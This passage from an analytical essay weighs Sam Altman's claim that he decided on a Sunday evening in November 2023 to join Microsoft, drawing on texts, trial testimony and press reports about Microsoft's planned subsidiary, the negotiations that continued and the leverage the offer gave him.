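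Critics could also point to departures, within a year, from the team Altman had written of keeping together. Sutskever, the chief scientist, left in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the team he had co-led, which worked on controlling AI systems more capable than people. Murati, the chief technology officer, announced her departure that September, on the same day as Bob McGrew, the chief research officer, and Barret Zoph, a vice president of research. Fortune (2024) reported that Altman told staff he would not pretend it was natural for the change to be so abrupt, "but we are not a normal company".

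In December 2024 OpenAI announced that it would unwind its capped-profit structure, a plan known internally as "Project Watershed". The 2025 restructuring turned the business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose, and left the nonprofit with a stake of roughly a quarter. Farrow concluded that OpenAI is now functionally a for-profit institution. A critic would see a clear sequence in which the nonprofit's directors tried to use their power and lost, and within two years the nonprofit was a minority shareholder.

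OpenAI replies that the nonprofit still controls the company, and the nonprofit's stake has made it one of the richest nonprofits in the world. Altman says he has had to adapt to changing circumstances. Fortune (2024) pointed out that many dozens of employees were still working on AI safety after the safety departures of May 2024, but asked whether they felt able to speak out.

None of this is much evidence of what Altman wanted in November 2023. The restructuring plan became public 13 months later, by which time OpenAI's need for money had grown enormously. People leave companies for many reasons, and it would have been stranger for Sutskever to stay long under a man he had voted to fire. The commercial push also predated the crisis. Murati's 2022 notes record that the goal people at OpenAI cited most that year was $100 million in revenue, and Altman had told employees that Microsoft's next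 investment depended on it. He may have believed all along that the mission needed a rich, fast-growing company with him in charge, in which case he would have made most of the same decisions as someone who simply wanted to run such a company.

Farrow dealt with Altman repeatedly over more than a year of reporting and came away thinking that Altman was not a villain and often believes what he is saying in the moment. If Farrow is right, Altman could have spent five days fighting for control and still have meant everything he wrote in the post.

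## Was the move to Microsoft a decision or a bargaining position?

Altman wrote in his post that he decided on Sunday evening to join Microsoft, and that this was clearly the best path for him and the team. Private messages and sworn testimony support his timing. They also show that he was trying to return to OpenAI that Sunday, and reporters found he was still trying on Monday and Tuesday.

### The subsidiary

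Microsoft began its plan while Altman was still talking to the directors. At 7:42 a.m. on Saturday, California time, Nadella texted Altman to ask if he was free. Altman was on the phone with the board, so Nadella asked him to call back afterwards and said he had "one idea". Nadella didn't say what it was, but by that evening Microsoft's lawyers had designed a new company for Altman and anyone who followed him.

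At 8:25 p.m. Nadella sent Altman a message from Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, according to court exhibits reported by GeekWire. Smith wrote that the papers to create a subsidiary called Microsoft RAI Inc., for "responsible artificial intelligence", were ready to file as soon as the Washington Secretary of State's office opened on Monday. Microsoft would then fund the subsidiary and "support Sam in whatever way is needed". Smith said Microsoft was "ready to go if that's the direction we need to head".

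Altman replied "kk", a casual "okay" that shows little more than that he acknowledged Smith's message, which described a conditional option. Gulf News' *Microsoft boss 'proud' of profit-making OpenAI investment* reports that Microsoft had established the subsidiary by the morning after the firing. That is too early, because Microsoft still had to file the papers as of Saturday night.

Nadella had reason to hurry. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's head of research, had resigned on Friday night along with a handful of other researchers. Kevin Scott told his Microsoft colleagues that a "whole horde" of employees had contacted Altman and Brockman to say they would resign too. Nadella testified that he didn't want them to "get picked off by these recruiters" (Luciano-Adams, 2026, *Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership with OpenAI*). His fear that Altman and Brockman would start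 their own company was also justified, since Altman had considered it on Friday.

In his deposition, Nadella confirmed that Microsoft had put the cost of absorbing OpenAI's staff at roughly $25 billion, enough to match their pay and unvested equity. The American Bazaar gives nearly the same figure from his trial testimony. But *Microsoft CEO Defends Role In OpenAI's Rehiring Of Altman* (Atkins, 2026) reports that he acknowledged on the stand having offered up to $29 billion to bring Altman and others over. Microsoft had not yet spent either sum, and the two are compatible if $25 billion was the estimate and $29 billion the ceiling, as "up to" naturally suggests.

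Even the lower sum was nearly twice what Microsoft had invested in OpenAI, and it came to about $32 million for each of OpenAI's 770 employees. Investors welcomed the news of the hiring without knowing the price. On With Kara Swisher (2023), the podcast on which Nadella explained the hiring that week, credited the news with adding $56 billion to Microsoft's market value.

An estimate is easy to make, and Microsoft never had to pay, but Nadella made the offer in front of his shareholders and customers and would have found it very hard to withdraw if several hundred researchers had accepted. He said in his deposition that hiring them was "definitely not my preferred thing" but that he was choosing "in a world of bad choices". He thought the worst outcome was for them to join Microsoft's competitors. Nadella was therefore describing a real second choice, with good commercial reasons unrelated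 to getting Altman his old job back.

### Sunday evening

Chang, Ludlow and colleagues (2023) reported that by early Sunday afternoon in California, the talks had reached an impasse over the makeup and role of OpenAI's board. The Verge's *The deal to bring Sam Altman back to OpenAI* (2023), relaying Bloomberg, described Murati, the interim chief executive, as trying to rehire Altman and Brockman "in some sort of role" while the directors tried to replace her. Altman asked her by text whether D'Angelo knew that she had rehired him, and she said yes. So around the time Altman decided to join Microsoft, Murati considered him rehired, though the directors plainly did not.

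Murati and Altman exchanged 78 texts over 14 hours, according to Field. In one, Altman told her that D'Angelo was "trying to get the board to agree to a configuration". Altman and Nadella had replied that it "doesn't work" and that they needed to "start preparing for plan b". Altman did not define plan b, but it was almost certainly the Microsoft subsidiary, since Nadella was part of the conversation and his lawyers had the papers ready.

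The phrase "plan B" is a little at odds with the return post's description of the move as the best path, though a plan B becomes the best path once plan A fails. The later texts show plan A failing. Altman asked Murati whether things looked "directionally good or bad", adding that Nadella and others were anxious. She answered, "Directionally very bad". The directors would not let him join their meeting and had gone through with her all the reasons he could not be chief executive.

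Altman offered to walk away if that would help, though he said he wasn't sure what to do if the directors were "ramped up for crazy lawsuits against me". He also asked why they had been "saying all weekend they wanted me back". Murati told him the directors wanted a new chief executive in place that night and that it was "rando twitch guy", meaning Shear. She hoped Nadella could "help undo this". Big Technology's *Satya, Sam To Take The Stand This Week* quotes the same phrases about the outlook and Shear, which people later turned into memes and songs.

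Field puts the "directionally" exchange at about 2:30 a.m. on Monday, which cannot be Pacific time. Fortune (2023) puts the Microsoft news, which seemed to end the affair, at around 3 a.m. Eastern time, or midnight in San Francisco. The old board had announced Shear before that, so at 2:30 a.m. in California Altman would have been asking who was getting his old job hours after the answer was public, and after his own new job was public too.

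The timestamp is most likely in Coordinated Universal Time, which is eight hours ahead of California in November. That would put the exchange at about 6:30 p.m. on Sunday, when it would make sense for Murati to write that the directors wanted someone in place "tonight". If Field left the other times unconverted too, the 14-hour thread ran from roughly Sunday morning to midnight, rather than from Sunday evening into Monday. The order of events is the same either way, because Shear's name was evidently news to Altman when Murati texted it.

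That order of events supports Altman's account. He learned that the directors would not take him back and had chosen someone else, and within hours Nadella announced that Altman and Brockman would join Microsoft. "Sun evening" is accurate. "It was clear" is also fair, at least if he meant that he had only one good offer left. It describes his state of mind all evening less well, since he had also been offering to walk away and wondering whether the directors would sue him.

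### Still negotiating on Monday

Altman kept trying to return to OpenAI after Microsoft announced that he would join, which suggests he had not settled on Microsoft. The Verge's *Sam Altman is still trying to return as OpenAI CEO* (2023), published on Monday, cited multiple sources who said that he and Brockman would still go back if the remaining directors who had fired him stepped aside. The sources called Microsoft's announcement a "holding pattern" and said the company had needed some resolution before the stock market opened.

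Those sources were anonymous, and anyone on Altman's side had an interest in letting the directors know that he was still available. The Verge also found that he was not yet in Microsoft's internal directory, but that means little on the first working day after a midnight announcement. His own posts are better evidence. On Monday he wrote that "we are all going to work together some way or other", as quoted in Neowin's *Believe it or not, Sam Altman might actually return to OpenAI* (2023), without saying which company they would work for.

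Later that day Altman wrote that his and Nadella's top priority "remains to ensure openai continues to thrive". The Verge pointed out that it was hard to see how OpenAI could thrive if he and more than 700 of its employees left for Microsoft, and it could not really have done so. The post makes much more sense if Altman still hoped to go back, or wanted to reassure customers while it was undecided whether he would return.

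Nadella was no firmer about whether Altman would join Microsoft. Jon Fortt opened a CNBC (2023) interview by asking whether Altman was going to be a Microsoft employee, and Nadella said he wanted Altman and Brockman to have "a fantastic home if they're not going to be in OpenAI". Asked where the staff would end up, he said the choice belonged to OpenAI's board, management and employees, and that he was "open to both options". Fortune (2023) noted that on Bloomberg Television he avoided saying whether Altman was technically a Microsoft employee. But he also spoke as though the matter were settled, telling CNBC's viewers that Altman had chosen Microsoft once and "he chose Microsoft again".

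Nadella had reasons to speak of both outcomes, Altman joining Microsoft and Altman returning to OpenAI. Customers wanted to hear that Microsoft would keep its access to the people behind its AI products, and it would keep that access either way. The Irish Times reported that Nadella would not oppose Altman's reinstatement and thought Microsoft benefited whether Altman ran OpenAI or worked at Microsoft. "Irrespective of where Sam is, he's working with Microsoft", Nadella said in the Bloomberg interview, according to BNN Bloomberg.

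Many observers noticed the hedging at the time. BGR titled its 2023 article *Satya Nadella Doesn't Know If Sam Altman Actually Works For Microsoft*. The introduction to Nadella's podcast interview with Kara Swisher used the phrases "presumed arrival" and "if Microsoft does retain" him. NBC DFW reported that it became "less evident" during Monday that the two men would join Microsoft. On Tuesday Patel and Heath wrote that news of the move had begun to "slowly fade", that Altman still wanted to return to OpenAI, and that Shear was helping to mediate the talks, which might end his own job.

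SemiAnalysis' *Microsoft Swallows OpenAI's Core Team* treated the move as done, although others doubted it. It predicted packages of more than $10 million for people who had spent several years at OpenAI, and dismissed the idea that they would rather join a startup. Its pay prediction was reasonable, and even modest compared with Microsoft's own estimate. But a writer who looked only at money and computing power could easily miss that Altman was still bargaining to get his job back.

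OpenAI's executives were also bargaining. A memo to staff from Anna Makanju, one of them, described "intense discussions" over "mutually acceptable options" and said the two sides would speak again the next morning. Early on Monday, by Field's account, Murati texted Scott at Microsoft that they were "close to having the board resign". When he asked, "For real this time?", she said it seemed so, because Sutskever had "signed our petition". The time of this exchange may need the same correction as the times of her texts with Altman. Either way, Scott, one of Microsoft's most senior executives, was following the effort to restore Altman within hours of Microsoft's announcement that it had hired Altman.

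"Decided" is too strong if it means that Altman had made up his mind to leave OpenAI for good. The evidence better fits a conditional decision. On Sunday evening he accepted that he would go to Microsoft unless the directors gave way, and he kept working to make them give way. A person can honestly call that a decision, particularly in a 69-word post. But the post doesn't mention that he kept pursuing a return to OpenAI in the meantime, so readers who knew only the post would have thought he chose Microsoft on Sunday and changed course on Tuesday when a better offer appeared.

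### How the job offer gave him leverage

Toner testified at trial that Microsoft's willingness to hire everyone "changed the calculus for us" about the best way to pursue the nonprofit's mission. Luciano-Adams quotes her as saying that it "significantly increased the credibility of employees' threats" to leave en masse and gave Altman "significantly more leverage to demand his own reinstatement".

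An employee who threatens to quit usually has a lot to lose, and the employer knows it. At OpenAI, anyone who left alone would have given up pay, unvested equity, and the colleagues who made the work worth doing. Microsoft offered to replace the money and hire the colleagues too, under Altman. Each person could also expect the others to go, which made leaving less risky. So the directors had much less reason to think the staff would back down.

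The offer also changed what a mass resignation would mean for the mission. In her texts, Murati told Altman that the directors didn't want his "hand on agi". On that view, losing the company might have been acceptable if its researchers scattered across the industry. But if nearly all of them moved to Microsoft together, Altman would still be leading the effort to build AGI, with more computing power, and the nonprofit would have no say over him. Toner did not say this in the testimony that Luciano-Adams reports, but it would explain why the offer changed her view of the mission as well as her estimate of who would leave.

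Toner had reason to blame Microsoft, since otherwise she and her colleagues had simply lost. But Sutskever, who ended the week on the other side, supports her account. He also treated Microsoft's offer as a turning point when he explained why he changed sides.

OpenAI's executives threatened on Friday night to leave, and Scott's "horde" had been talking about resigning before anyone at Microsoft drafted incorporation papers. Microsoft's offer made the existing threat easier to believe. Nadella told the court that he had wanted to help OpenAI's board "get control of their own employees", but publicly promising jobs to all of them could hardly have done that.

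During the crisis, Fortt suggested to Nadella that Microsoft would come out with more leverage over OpenAI, because Altman would either go back with more control or come to Microsoft. "I don't think of this as leverage", Nadella said. He then talked about how deeply the companies were partnered and about "all of the dependency OpenAI has on Microsoft", a dependency that most people would call leverage.

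Altman could have used the Microsoft job as leverage and still been willing to take it. A real fallback gives a negotiator more power than a bluff because it holds up when the other side checks it. Microsoft had a name for the subsidiary, papers to file and an estimate of the cost. Altman later testified that the quieter life there had tempted him. If the directors had refused every proposal on Tuesday, he would probably have gone, since nobody has produced evidence of another plan nearly as advanced.

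It is harder to establish whether Altman meant to use the offer as pressure. He told Murati that he and Nadella had informed D'Angelo, a director, that they needed to start on plan b. Both men must have known that this would put pressure on the board. But it was also an honest warning, because it was true and people who are about to give up on a negotiation normally say so.

### Whether the team wanted to go

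In writing "the best path for me and the team", Altman also claimed to know what was good for several hundred other people, many of whom seem to have disagreed. In December 2023 Business Insider spoke to current and former employees who said they had not wanted to work for Microsoft. According to DailyAI's *OpenAI employees confess to using open letter as a bargaining chip* (2023), they saw Microsoft as slower and more bureaucratic than OpenAI, and they feared missing the share sale. Wccftech, summarizing the same reporting, says one former employee called the threat to join Microsoft a bluff and others felt pressure to sign the employee letter.

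These accounts are second-hand, and the people behind them spoke after Altman's return, when they risked nothing by saying they had never wanted to leave. The accounts also don't show what the staff would have done if he had gone, since someone can dislike Microsoft and still follow 700 colleagues there, especially if it replaces their equity. But they weaken any suggestion that the team was eager to go. Altman's phrase is easier to defend if "best" meant the least bad way to keep people together after the talks had failed, which is roughly how Nadella described his own choice.

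The mission is a more serious difficulty, because the post's first two sentences are hard to reconcile. Altman wrote that everything he did was in service of keeping the team and its mission together, and then that he had decided to join Microsoft. If he meant to go, he was prepared to take the team to a company the nonprofit did not govern. If he accepted the job mainly to get back to OpenAI, the first sentence is easier to believe, but "decided" is misleading.

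The team might have stayed together at Microsoft, but its mission would have depended on Altman and Nadella, without a nonprofit board that could overrule either of them. Altman's defenders can say that the mission would have moved with the people, and Nadella said something similar on Monday when he promised a home for those who wanted to do "the same work with the same mission at Microsoft". When Fortt asked how he could reassure people who worried about profit driving AI development, Nadella answered that a corporation's social contract was "to drive profitable solutions to the challenges of people and planet". He said Microsoft cared about safety and respected OpenAI's nonprofit structure. He did not offer to reproduce that structure at Microsoft, and no public company could easily have done so.
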